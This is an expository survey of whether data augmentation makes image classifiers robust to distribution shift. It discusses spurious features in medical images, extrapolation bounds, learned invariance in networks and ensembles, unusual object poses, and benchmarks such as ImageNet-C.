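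The model's stated probability would still depend on the mark. When the mark is randomised in a fifth of the copies, it is correct 86% of the time. For an image whose anatomy suggests illness, the best estimate of the probability of illness is 98% if the mark also indicates illness and 59% if it does not. A hospital that sends only patients above 80% to a specialist would refer the first patient but not the second. The estimate is 90% in both cases only if the mark is randomised in every copy.

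Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, give a more general account of why this works. They treat augmentation as an intervention, which deliberately changes how the inputs arise without changing the process that produces the outcome. Augmentation reduces the bias from hidden common causes when it acts along the spurious features. Randomising the mark does this, but rotation does not. Their theoretical results are for linear models, and the robustness they describe extends only over the support of the training data. The method also requires prior knowledge of which changes do not affect the outcome, so somebody must know about the mark, or at least suspect that the corner of the image carries no medical information.

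### Can risk minimisation only interpolate?

People often summarise these difficulties by saying that augmentation with risk minimisation can only interpolate between training environments (also called domains). This claim can be read in at least two ways, and it is false under one of them.

A model interpolates in the geometric sense when a new image is a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of training images. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites work showing that in high dimensions most test points are not such averages, even when they come from the training distribution. Networks that do well on ordinary test images are therefore already extrapolating in this sense.

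The other sense of interpolation concerns distributions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) defines it as performance on mixtures of the training domains. If a model has error R_e in domain e, and the new hospital is a mixture of these domains with shares λ_e, the model's error there is Σ λ_e R_e, which cannot exceed the largest R_e. This bound holds however the model was trained. But minimising the average risk does not ensure that the largest R_e is small, and the bound does not apply to Indiana, which is not a mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai.

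Augmentation adds environments to the list. If augmentation rotates images by up to 30 degrees, the guarantee also covers any other mixture of angles in that range, provided the error is low at each angle. It does not cover 45 degrees, and although some networks may handle that angle anyway, a low training risk does not ensure it.

*Risk Extrapolation* goes beyond mixtures by allowing some of the weights to be negative, as long as they still add up to 1. Suppose the scanner mark is right for 97% of the images at one training hospital and 93% at another, and the anatomy is right for 90% at both. The mark rule's errors of 3% and 7% are both below the anatomy rule's 10%, so a method that minimises the error at the worst training hospital would choose the mark. With weights of −1 and 2, however, the mark rule has an extrapolated error of 2 × 7% − 3% = 11%, while the anatomy rule still has 10%.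 The 11% is in effect the mark rule's error at a third hospital that continues the trend from the first to the second, where the mark is right only 89% of the time.

The method can also allow a higher training error to make the errors in different domains more equal. On Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, the model learned to ignore colour and succeeded on a test domain where the relation between colour and label was reversed. The method depends on variation among the training domains. If the mark were right for 95% of the images at both hospitals, its error rate would be the same at each, and the method would keep the shortcut. The method in *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also needs sufficiently diverse environments, as well as assumptions about causes, to separate an object's features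 from its background.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) argue in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that the common belief that ordinary risk minimisation cannot extrapolate is vague and lacks formal justification. They analysed a repeated game in which a learner chooses a model, an adversary presents a new combination of the training environments, and the learner updates the model. They found that extrapolation is much harder than interpolation computationally, but not much harder statistically. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a better rate of improvement on either task than risk minimisation or a version of it with added noise.

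This refutes the claim that risk minimisation is specifically to blame, but it gives little reassurance about new scanners, because the best available guarantee may still be poor. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume a strongly convex loss, which rules out deep networks, and their extrapolation only reweights the training environments. If no training hospital inverts its greyscale, no set of weights, positive or negative, produces an inverted radiograph.

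### What smoothness and composition can add

To reach such images, a developer has to assume something about how the correct answer depends on the image. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that generalisation depends on how strong this assumption is. The paper covers regression, where the model predicts a number, with squared error as the loss, and describes augmentation as a way to enlarge the support of the training distribution. If the true function is assumed only to be continuous, generalisation outside the support is impossible, because for any prediction function there is a possible true function that fits the training distribution equally well and makes the error arbitrarily large.

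Limiting how steep the functions can be bounds the extrapolation error. Suppose the outputs of the true function and the model each change by at most K per unit of distance, and the two functions agree on the support. At a distance δ from the support, they can differ by at most 2Kδ, so the squared error is at most 4K²δ². This is the bound Christiansen and colleagues give in the simplest case they treat. Doubling the distance quadruples the bound, and they conclude that extrapolating is reasonable only close to the support.

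Distance in pixel values is a poor guide to whether two images have the same diagnosis. Inverting the greyscale turns black pixels white, the largest possible change in their values, but leaves the diagnosis the same. A small nodule changes few pixels but can change the diagnosis. K and δ are both large here, so the bound is of little use. Knowing that inversion does not affect the diagnosis helps much more, because the developer can then convert inverted images back.

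Guarantees that rely on smoothness can also require a great deal of data. Ben-David's slides describe one for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. It assumes that the boundaries between classes pass through sparsely populated regions and that B is finite. The part of the error bound that depends on the number of examples m shrinks as m^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of dimensions. For a 10 × 10 pixel grayscale image (d = 100), halving this part of the bound takes 2¹⁰¹ times as many examples.

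Much stronger smoothness assumptions allow extrapolation. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives rates at which the error outside the training support falls for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one small region determine them everywhere else. The paper's theoretical estimators need an estimate of the test distribution's support. Holomorphic functions are a natural assumption in scientific machine learning, the paper's field. A diagnosis that jumps from "healthy" to "ill" at some boundary is not holomorphic, although the underlying probability of illness might be.

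Compositional structure helps with new combinations of familiar conditions. Suppose the brightness correction an image needs is the sum of one amount for the scanner and another for the patient's size. With ten scanners and ten sizes, measuring every scanner with one size and every size with one scanner takes 19 measurements, which are enough to predict the correction for all 100 combinations. If large patients need an extra correction on one particular scanner, the sum is wrong for that combination, and the 19 measurements may not reveal it. *Engression* (2023), which called the theory of nonlinear extrapolation quite limited, cites a 2023 analysis by Dong and Ma of additive functions like this one. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) similarly looks for structure in the training data that constrains the right predictions elsewhere. In each case the guarantee depends on the assumed structure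 being correct, and that assumption has to come from knowledge of the task.

### When real shifts overlap the training data

One could object that real changes are rarely so extreme. Ben-David and colleagues write that training and test distributions are often quite similar. A new hospital usually has mostly familiar kinds of scanner and patient, in different proportions, and in that case B is finite.

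It may still be very large, because ratios multiply. Take ten independent conditions, each affecting 10% of images in training and 20% in use. An image with all ten is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely in use, so with a true risk of 0.1% the bound exceeds 100%. But such images are also extremely rare, and the developer can set them aside. Images with at most five of the conditions make up 99.4% of those in use, and none of them is more than about 18 times as likely as in training. Counting all the others as errors gives

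R_Q′(f) ≤ 17.8 × 0.1% + 0.64% ≈ 2.4%

This guarantee is useful and shows that the reply can be right. But it requires that the developer know all the conditions that matter and their frequencies, that the model's training error be very low, and that the labels relate to the images in the same way in both places. The scanner mark violates the last requirement because the relation between mark and illness changes, even though the supports overlap completely.

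Overlap also does not guarantee that a learner can find a good model. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. According to Ben-David's slides, this can happen with B no larger than 2 and a very simple class of classifiers, one of which is perfect on the target. The formula requires about 870 trillion examples for black-and-white pictures of 10 × 10 pixels if the learner may fail 10% of the time and otherwise exceed the best error by up to 10 percentage points. This is a worst case over classes of classifiers, and few real tasks are likely to be that hard.

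For a model that already exists, labelled images from the new hospital are much more informative than the bound. With B = 20, showing that the error in use is below 1% requires a true risk below 0.05%, and showing that takes about 6,000 test images from P without an error (at 95% confidence). The same claim can be supported by 299 independent images from the new hospital without an error, with no need to estimate B.

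## What does a network learn from augmented images?

Even without a guarantee, a network trained on rotated images might learn something close to a general rule about rotation, which would also hold for images unlike those in its training set. Or it might learn separately what each kind of object looks like at each angle. Both kinds of network can get the same score on an ordinary test set, so to tell them apart, experimenters have to look at more than the score or test on images from a different source.

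### Nearly equal accuracy, very different networks

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues compared learned and built-in invariance on a task small enough for both to work well. They rotated MNIST digits by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, leaving out the 9 to avoid confusion with the 6. Their networks were five-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, with about 230,000 weights. One network had to learn invariance from the augmented images. In another, the first layer applied the same weights in all four orientations and pooled the results, so the output could not depend on the orientation. A third, discussed below, had an extra penalty in its loss. All three trained on augmented copies of 10,000 images. Moskalev and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sideways shifts instead of rotations.

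| Transformations | Source of invariance | Accuracy | Logit invariance error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rotations | Built in | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four rotations | Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Four rotations | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Three shifts | Built in | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Three shifts | Augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Three shifts | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

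The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit invariance error compares the scores for an image with the scores for its transformed copy, averaged over images and transformations:

LI = average of ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²

A network can have a large logit invariance error and still answer correctly. Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 10 and 0 when a digit is upright and 20 and 0 when it lies on its side. It assigns the same class a probability above 99.99% both times, but the logit invariance error is 50. Moskalev and colleagues therefore also used a more lenient measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, on which the augmented network did moderately well.

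Saliency similarity measures whether a network bases its answer on the same parts of an image after the image is rotated. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced the network's output. Moskalev and colleagues made one map for the original image and one for the rotated image, rotated the second map back, and scored how well the two matched, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same pattern). The augmented network scored 0.17, so it was mostly relying on different parts of a digit at different angles. Its internal representations of the same digit in different orientations were also often far apart, though still within the region for the right class. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a separate set of features for each orientation.

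Some caution is needed in interpreting the exact numbers. The logit invariance error has no natural scale, and doubling all of a network's scores quadruples it. The saliency maps kept only pixels with at least 90% of the maximum influence, so a small change in the ranking of pixels could change a map considerably. But the two measures agree, and the differences they show are large.

A hospital should care which pixels a network uses if its images are going to change, but otherwise it might reasonably care only that the answers are right. Moskalev and colleagues simulated such a change by gradually blending the digits into clothing images from FashionMNIST, and measured how much the networks' output probabilities changed under rotation. This test needs no correct labels, since an invariant network gives a shoe the same answer at every angle, even though that answer can only be a digit. The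 invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated rapidly, even with a slight drift towards clothing. The network with built-in invariance stayed invariant throughout, as its design guarantees. It also retained more of its accuracy, although accuracy means little at the far end of the blend, where no digit is the right label.

Larger networks had shown similar behaviour on photographs some years earlier. Azulay and Weiss (2019), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that a small shift could drastically change a network's prediction. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over the image, but they also skip positions between layers, so a shift can change the output. Augmentation made the networks invariant to shifts only on images very similar to typical training images. In the same year Engstrom, Tran and colleagues,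 in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched for the small rotation and shift that most harmed the network's prediction on each image, and found that ordinary augmentation gave relatively little protection.

### Penalising the difference

If augmentation leaves the scores free to vary with the angle, a developer can add the variation to the loss. The third network in the table minimised

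task loss + ν · LI

where the weight ν was large enough to bring saliency similarity to about 0.95. The resulting invariance survived the drift to clothing. However, accuracy on rotated digits fell to 87.9%, which is 6.7 points below the network with built-in invariance.

Moskalev and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with what they call spectral decay. They analyse a network that only multiplies the image by a matrix W, with a single image x and a single rotation G. Let ε = x − Gx be the difference between the image and its rotated copy. The penalty is then ½‖Wε‖², and gradient descent in very small steps gives

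W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt)

The network's response to the pattern ε decays towards zero, while its response to anything perpendicular to ε stays the same. The largest singular value of W, which measures the strongest response to any input change, can therefore fall but not rise. Real training involves thousands of images, each with its own differences. A network can lower the penalty on all of them at once by responding less to everything, because this makes its outputs for different images more similar.

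The proof covers only the linear case and shows only that sensitivity does not grow. In experiments, however, Moskalev and colleagues found considerably lower sensitivity with three versions of the penalty, for both rotations and shifts. This lower sensitivity seems likely to have reduced accuracy. Invariance itself cannot be the cause, since the network with built-in invariance was the most accurate of the three.

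### A digit that never stands upright

In these experiments, every digit appeared in every orientation during training. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, made copies of each MNIST digit at eight angles, 45 degrees apart, but left all the upright images of one class, such as the 5s, out of the training set. The networks still saw 5s at the other seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight. A network that had learned that turning a digit does not change what it is should recognize an upright 5.

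Perin and Deny tested a perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another), leaving out each of the ten digits in turn. All three did about as well on ordinary held-out images as on the training images, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes did not help, but adding more angles did, and with enough of them all three networks could recognize the missing pose.

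To explain this, Perin and Deny used the theory of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, training a network amounts to kernel regression. The prediction for a new image is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend on a measure of similarity between images that the architecture fixes in advance. Take one image from each of two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and rotate each to N angles. If the similarities between these 2N images follow a regular pattern around the circle, the error on a single withheld image is

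error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all the λ's)

The λ's are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities. λ_N is the total similarity of an image to its own class, including itself, minus its total similarity to the other class. When the classes are well separated, λ_N is large and the error is small. The average in the denominator grows when neighbouring rotations of an image are almost identical by this measure of similarity, which also makes the error small. The error depends on the distance between the classes and on how densely the rotated copies fill each orbit.

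The smallest possible case has N = 2, with each of two digits upright and upside down. Let b be the similarity between an image and its own upside-down copy, and a its similarity to each image of the other digit, on a scale where an image has similarity 1 to itself. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and λ_N = 1 + b − 2a. If the withheld image has the label +1, the formula gives:

| Similarity to the other digit (a) | Similarity to own rotated copy (b) | Error | Prediction |
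|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.01 | −1.01 (wrong class) |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | +0.18 (right class) |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | +0.57 (right class) |

In the top row, the missing image looks more like the other digit than like its own rotated copy, and the network's prediction is wrong. Making the two digits less alike corrects the prediction, and so does making the copies of the same digit more alike. Sampling more angles makes neighboring copies more alike, because strokes turned by 10 degrees overlap the original much more than strokes turned by 45. The network then classifies the missing image correctly because it has seen almost the same picture. In all three rows, the network also sees the other digit in both poses, but it learns nothing about rotation from them that it can apply to the missing image.

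This theory relies on rough approximations. Real networks have finite width, and the similarities between MNIST digits are irregular, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make them regular, a step for which they claim no prior justification. Even so, the theory roughly reproduced how the accuracy of an ordinary trained perceptron rose with the number of angles. The rise was gradual, with no sudden jump to suggest that the network had learned the symmetry. The theory also predicts zero error for a convolutional network built to be fully invariant to shifts, and the experiment with shifted digits matched this prediction. The same network also did surprisingly well on rotations, for which it has no built-in invariance. Perin and Deny speculate that it detects local structure that rotation preserves, so their pessimism about ordinary architectures may not apply equally to all of them.

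### Common classes and rare ones

A developer can avoid the problem of the missing pose by rotating the images of every class. This does not work for changes that nobody can program. If a hospital has images from a new scanner only for common diagnoses, it has to hope that the network will apply what it learned from those images to rare diagnoses.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this kind of transfer with 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. They made the training set very uneven, with 4,828 of its 7,864 images in the largest class and five in the smallest. They changed each image once, at random, and made a separate dataset for each kind of change: rotation, background brightness and stroke thickness. The changes were the same for all classes, so a network could in principle learn from the large classes to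 ignore them and do the same for the small ones. To test whether it did, they measured the divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after a new random change, much as Moskalev and colleagues did.

For all three kinds of change, the networks were less invariant on the smaller classes. Showing the images of rare classes more often narrowed the gap somewhat, but a clear gap remained, probably because a repeated image still shows only one rotation. In another version of the experiment, every class had the same number of original characters, and the large classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them. The gap remained, so it was mostly due to differences in the variety of transformations seen in each class.

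Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network to generate the variation. It learned from the whole dataset, without class labels, how images differ in lighting or background, and then produced new variants of the images in rare classes. On a set of German traffic signs with many rare classes, this raised the average accuracy per class from 64.5% to 75.2% for one training method, and from 77.3% to 81.4% for a better one. The method therefore transfers some variation that a classifier does not transfer by itself. The generated variants lowered accuracy on the largest classes, so the researchers used them only for classes below a certain size. The variants did not improve accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 8,142 species, by far the most classes of any dataset tested. The generator may not have been powerful enough to preserve what distinguishes one species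 from another.

### Why an ensemble can do better than its members

A theoretical result about ensembles also supports augmentation. To make an ensemble, a developer trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their outputs. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that an ensemble trained with full augmentation is equivariant on every input, including images unlike anything in the training set. This holds at every stage, including before training begins.

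The proof has demanding conditions. The ensemble has infinitely many members, each of them infinitely wide. The transformations form a finite group, such as the four quarter-turns, and the training set contains every transformed copy of every image. The loss is the squared error. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed several of these conditions. Their theorem covers networks of ordinary width, random augmentation, and continuous groups such as rotation by any angle. It still requires the average over all possible starting weights, and it adds two conditions:

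- The random starting weights must have a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged. The usual bell curve can satisfy this.
- The architecture must not favour any orientation. If a network with certain filters is allowed, the network with the same filters rotated must be allowed too. Square filters meet this condition, but lopsided ones do not.

The argument is about weights, so it holds regardless of which images the network has seen. Suppose that training can produce a network that misreads digits lying on their left side. Rotating all its filters gives another network that makes the same mistakes at a different orientation. Training is equally likely to produce either network, because their starting weights are equally likely and the augmented loss treats all orientations alike. Averaged over all the networks that training could produce, performance is therefore the same at every orientation.

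This fits well with what Moskalev and colleagues found. The symmetry is a property of the population of possible networks as a whole. A hospital installs only one network drawn from that population, and the theorems set no limit on how much that network's answers depend on orientation.

Gerken and Kessel compared single networks with ensembles at predicting the energy of a small grid of magnets, which does not change when the grid turns by 90 degrees. On inputs far outside the training range, the predictions of single networks varied under these turns by about 82% of the average energy, compared with 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks. They also trained convolutional networks on FashionMNIST images augmented with quarter-turns and tested them on handwritten digits. A single network gave the same answer as for the original image on about 80% of the turned copies. An ensemble of 100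 networks, with roughly the same number of weights in total, did so on about 95%. Nordenfors and Flinth trained 1,000 small networks on digits and tested the ensemble on greyscale photographs, where it gave the same answer on about 96% of the turned copies.

How many members does a useful ensemble need? For an image on which the members' outputs have variance Σ, Gerken and Kessel show that an ensemble of M wide networks is within δ of the ideal average, except with probability p, if

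M > (2Σ/δ²) · ln(1/(p√π))

If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes 20 networks to come within 0.05 of the ideal average with 95% confidence, and 1,939 to come within 0.005. A small ensemble can therefore be much closer to invariance than a single network, but unlike a network with built-in invariance, it is never exactly invariant. In tests on tissue slides from patients with bowel cancer, Gerken and Kessel found that even ensembles of five networks were more invariant than single networks.

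The theorems apply only to transformations that form a group, so they do not cover changes that cannot be undone. Dense fog, for example, hides part of a road scene, and no transformation can recover the hidden part.

### Objects in unusual poses

Rotating a photograph only moves its pixels. Turning the object itself in three dimensions hides some parts and reveals others, so no program can work out the new image from the old one without knowing the object's shape. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas et al., 2024) cites a 2023 study by Abbas and Deny in which networks trained on rotated photographs did well on new rotated photographs but still had trouble with objects turned in three dimensions.

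Ollikka and colleagues used computer models of 51 everyday objects and made 147 images of them, some upright and some in unusual poses. People and networks chose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
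| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The last three are vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the unusual poses because another network had misclassified them, which made the test somewhat unfair to the networks. On the remaining unusual poses, the five vision networks averaged 80.0%, which is better but still far below people's score. The best of the five had trained on 3.6 billion images. People did much worse when they saw the image for only 40 milliseconds, scoring 69.8% on unusual poses, so recognising such poses seems to take extra processing time.

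Gemini's result shows that a neural network can recognise objects in unusual poses, but it is unclear why Gemini succeeded. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may be able to compare the image with each of the two names before they answer, as people can, or that Gemini's training data were different. If Gemini succeeded only because it had seen more objects from more angles, its result would be little evidence that it could handle new kinds of variation.

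All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Most newer orientation tests require models to report an image's orientation instead of ignoring it. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell how far a photograph had been turned. All of them recognised upright images well and most did well on upside-down ones, but quarter-turns were harder. In one comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on images turned by 270 degrees fell from 0.44 to 0.17. The task needs equivariance, and a perfectly invariant network could not do it, so these errors are not failures of invariance.

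*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on eye charts where the answer is the direction each symbol faces. When all the symbols faced right, as is usual, every model read between 88% and 100% of them correctly. When they all faced up, GPT read about 97%, but Claude and Gemini read none in their fast modes. With more time to reason, Claude reached 35.1% and Gemini 6.8%. Yet Claude's fast mode read 98.7% of the symbols on charts with mixed directions. Its failure therefore seems to depend on the whole chart and not just on the direction of a single symbol, and a test that used only mixed charts would have missed it.

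*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) examined the internal representations of large vision networks using pairs of images that showed either the same object from two angles or an object and its mirror image. Networks trained without labels, such as DINOv3, or on images with captions, such as CLIP, captured the geometry better than networks trained on labelled classes. Larger rotations were harder for the networks, as they are for people, and the middle layers held more of the information than the last ones. These networks evidently represent something about three-dimensional shape, but a developer who uses only the final output may not benefit from it. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (December 2025) found that performance generally declined as the difference in viewpoint grew. DINOv3 and CLIP held up best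 overall, while some other networks declined substantially at extreme angles.

The choice of test images can hide such weaknesses. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a large collection of everyday objects for training networks to estimate orientation, reports that existing datasets are strongly biased towards certain viewpoints. The best earlier general-purpose model scored only 23.8 and 47.4 on Every9D-22M's test images for coarse accuracy, which allows errors of up to 30 degrees. Networks trained on a wider range of viewpoints, however, did considerably worse on ImageNet3D, an older benchmark where a bias towards the angles from which people usually take photographs improves a network's score.

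## Does augmentation protect against changes nobody anticipated?

A developer who expects a particular change can often write a program to simulate it in the training images. But a camera in a car or a hospital will eventually produce images with a defect that nobody thought of. Training on many disturbances might also help with new ones. Researchers test this by leaving some disturbances out of the training data and then measuring accuracy on them.

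### Fifteen ways to damage a photograph

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took test photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object, and wrote programs to damage them in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. These "corruptions" fall into four families: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital defects (such as heavy JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15 corruptions but allow training on other distortions.

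Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an older one. If E_{s,c} is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, the residual network used in most of the experiments below, scored 76.7, so it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean photographs it made only 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%). ResNet-50 therefore lost much of its advantage over AlexNet when the images were corrupted.

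The benchmark score is again an average that weights every corruption equally, however often each occurs in use. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57 for changes in brightness but 89 for frosted-glass blur. A companion test, ImageNet-P, comes closer to measuring invariance. It counts how often a network's answer changes from one frame to the next in a sequence of very slightly altered frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the networks of the time surprisingly unstable.

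### Does one kind of noise prepare a network for another?

The most discouraging result comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which slightly predates ImageNet-C. The researchers sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog and chair, so guessing would score 6.25%. They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions and compared the networks with people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Each network easily beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the training sometimes raised its accuracy on other distortions a little and sometimes lowered it.

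The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on all the distortions except one of the two noises. Both did well on the eight distortions they had trained on, but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses these images and networks to compare the errors of people and machines.

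A second experiment gave a more hopeful result. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. Its accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, which were not in its training data, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Its accuracy on clean photographs barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

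Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far more severe noise. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, whereas Rusak and colleagues improved one that was already trained, so both results can be right. The gain of 4.8 points is modest, about a seventh of the gap in accuracy between corrupted and clean photographs. It also depended on the strength of the noise. Rusak and colleagues found the best strength by looking at scores on ImageNet-C, but a developer preparing for an unknown disturbance has no scores on that disturbance to guide the choice.

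### Gains follow resemblance

Training on one disturbance helps with some others but not all. To examine why, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained networks with various augmentations, none of which included blur, and tested them on motion blur. Augmentations that shifted or turned the image helped, while changes of colour did not. This was because their programs overlaid several altered copies of each image, and slightly shifted copies look blurred when overlaid.

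To measure such resemblances, they used the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that this layer computes for image x. A transformation t is then described by the average change it causes:

v(t) = average over images of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption c is the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest of many random samples a from the scheme:

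d = min_a ‖v(a) − average of v(c)‖

They used the nearest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise (a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise) and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. The distance between the centres of the mixture and the impulse noise distribution grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell, so it predicted the error badly.

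Mintun and colleagues then combined nine basic transformations in all 512 possible ways and trained a network with each combination. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance and the error had a rank correlation above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the order of the 512 combinations was the same by both measures. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between photographs.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty of the two sets the same for a network with ordinary training. The table gives error rates on both sets for ResNet-50.

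| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new set | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on the new set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops and flips only | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
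| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, kept only an eighth of its gain. AugMix, which blends several differently altered copies of the image, kept more than half. Five other networks, which did not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness, showed no consistent drop, and three did better on the new set, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

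The averages hide large differences between corruptions. The strongest combination in the table cut the error on one striped pattern from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on a corruption called "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 74.3%. On eight of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had average errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training, so someone who tested only those eight would have concluded that neither method helps with new corruptions.

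Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to machine learning with a very small dataset, in which each corruption is one example. If the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C were a random sample of all those that could affect a camera's images, Hoeffding's inequality would give their average score a margin of error of ±35 percentage points, however many photographs the benchmark contained. The corruptions were not chosen at random, so even this margin understates the uncertainty.

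The distance measure doesn't always predict performance. Every method in the table did better on one of the new noises, although the measure had placed that noise far from ImageNet-C. The measure also requires a program or a set of examples for the corruption, so researchers can use it to explain a failure afterwards but not to rule one out for a disturbance nobody has described. The results still support adding dissimilar transformations to an augmentation scheme, since this lowers accuracy only slightly and gives the scheme a better chance of including something close to a corruption nobody anticipated.

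It is less clear how much of this applies to photographs that have not been digitally altered. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that some augmentations helped consistently with real changes in texture and fine detail, but not with some other changes, such as geography. Mintun and colleagues say that a study by Taori and colleagues reached a conflicting conclusion about whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real ones, and suggest that the artificial and real images may have been more alike in one study than in the other.

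### Letting a network choose the disturbance

Instead of listing disturbances, a developer can have a second network invent them. Rusak and colleagues trained a generator to produce noise that made the classifier fail as often as possible, while the classifier trained on the generator's output:

min over classifiers f of max over generators of E[loss(f(x + noise), y)]

The total strength of the noise was fixed, and the generator had to treat every pixel independently. To measure the effect of training against the generator, the researchers increased the amount of Gaussian noise on each photograph until the network's answer was wrong. The median amount needed was 39.0 for the original network, 74.8 after training on Gaussian noise and 136.7 after training against the generator. However, accuracy on corruptions other than noise rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%. When the researchers let the generator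 produce small clumps instead of single pixels, accuracy on artificial snow improved, as expected if training helps with corruptions that resemble the training noise.

Training on worst-case changes can also make a network worse at handling other changes. In adversarial training, a program searches for a tiny change to each image that misleads the network, and the network trains on the altered images. One ResNet-50 trained this way scored 32.0% on the corruptions other than noise, ten percentage points below a network with ordinary training. The gap was largest for fog and low contrast.

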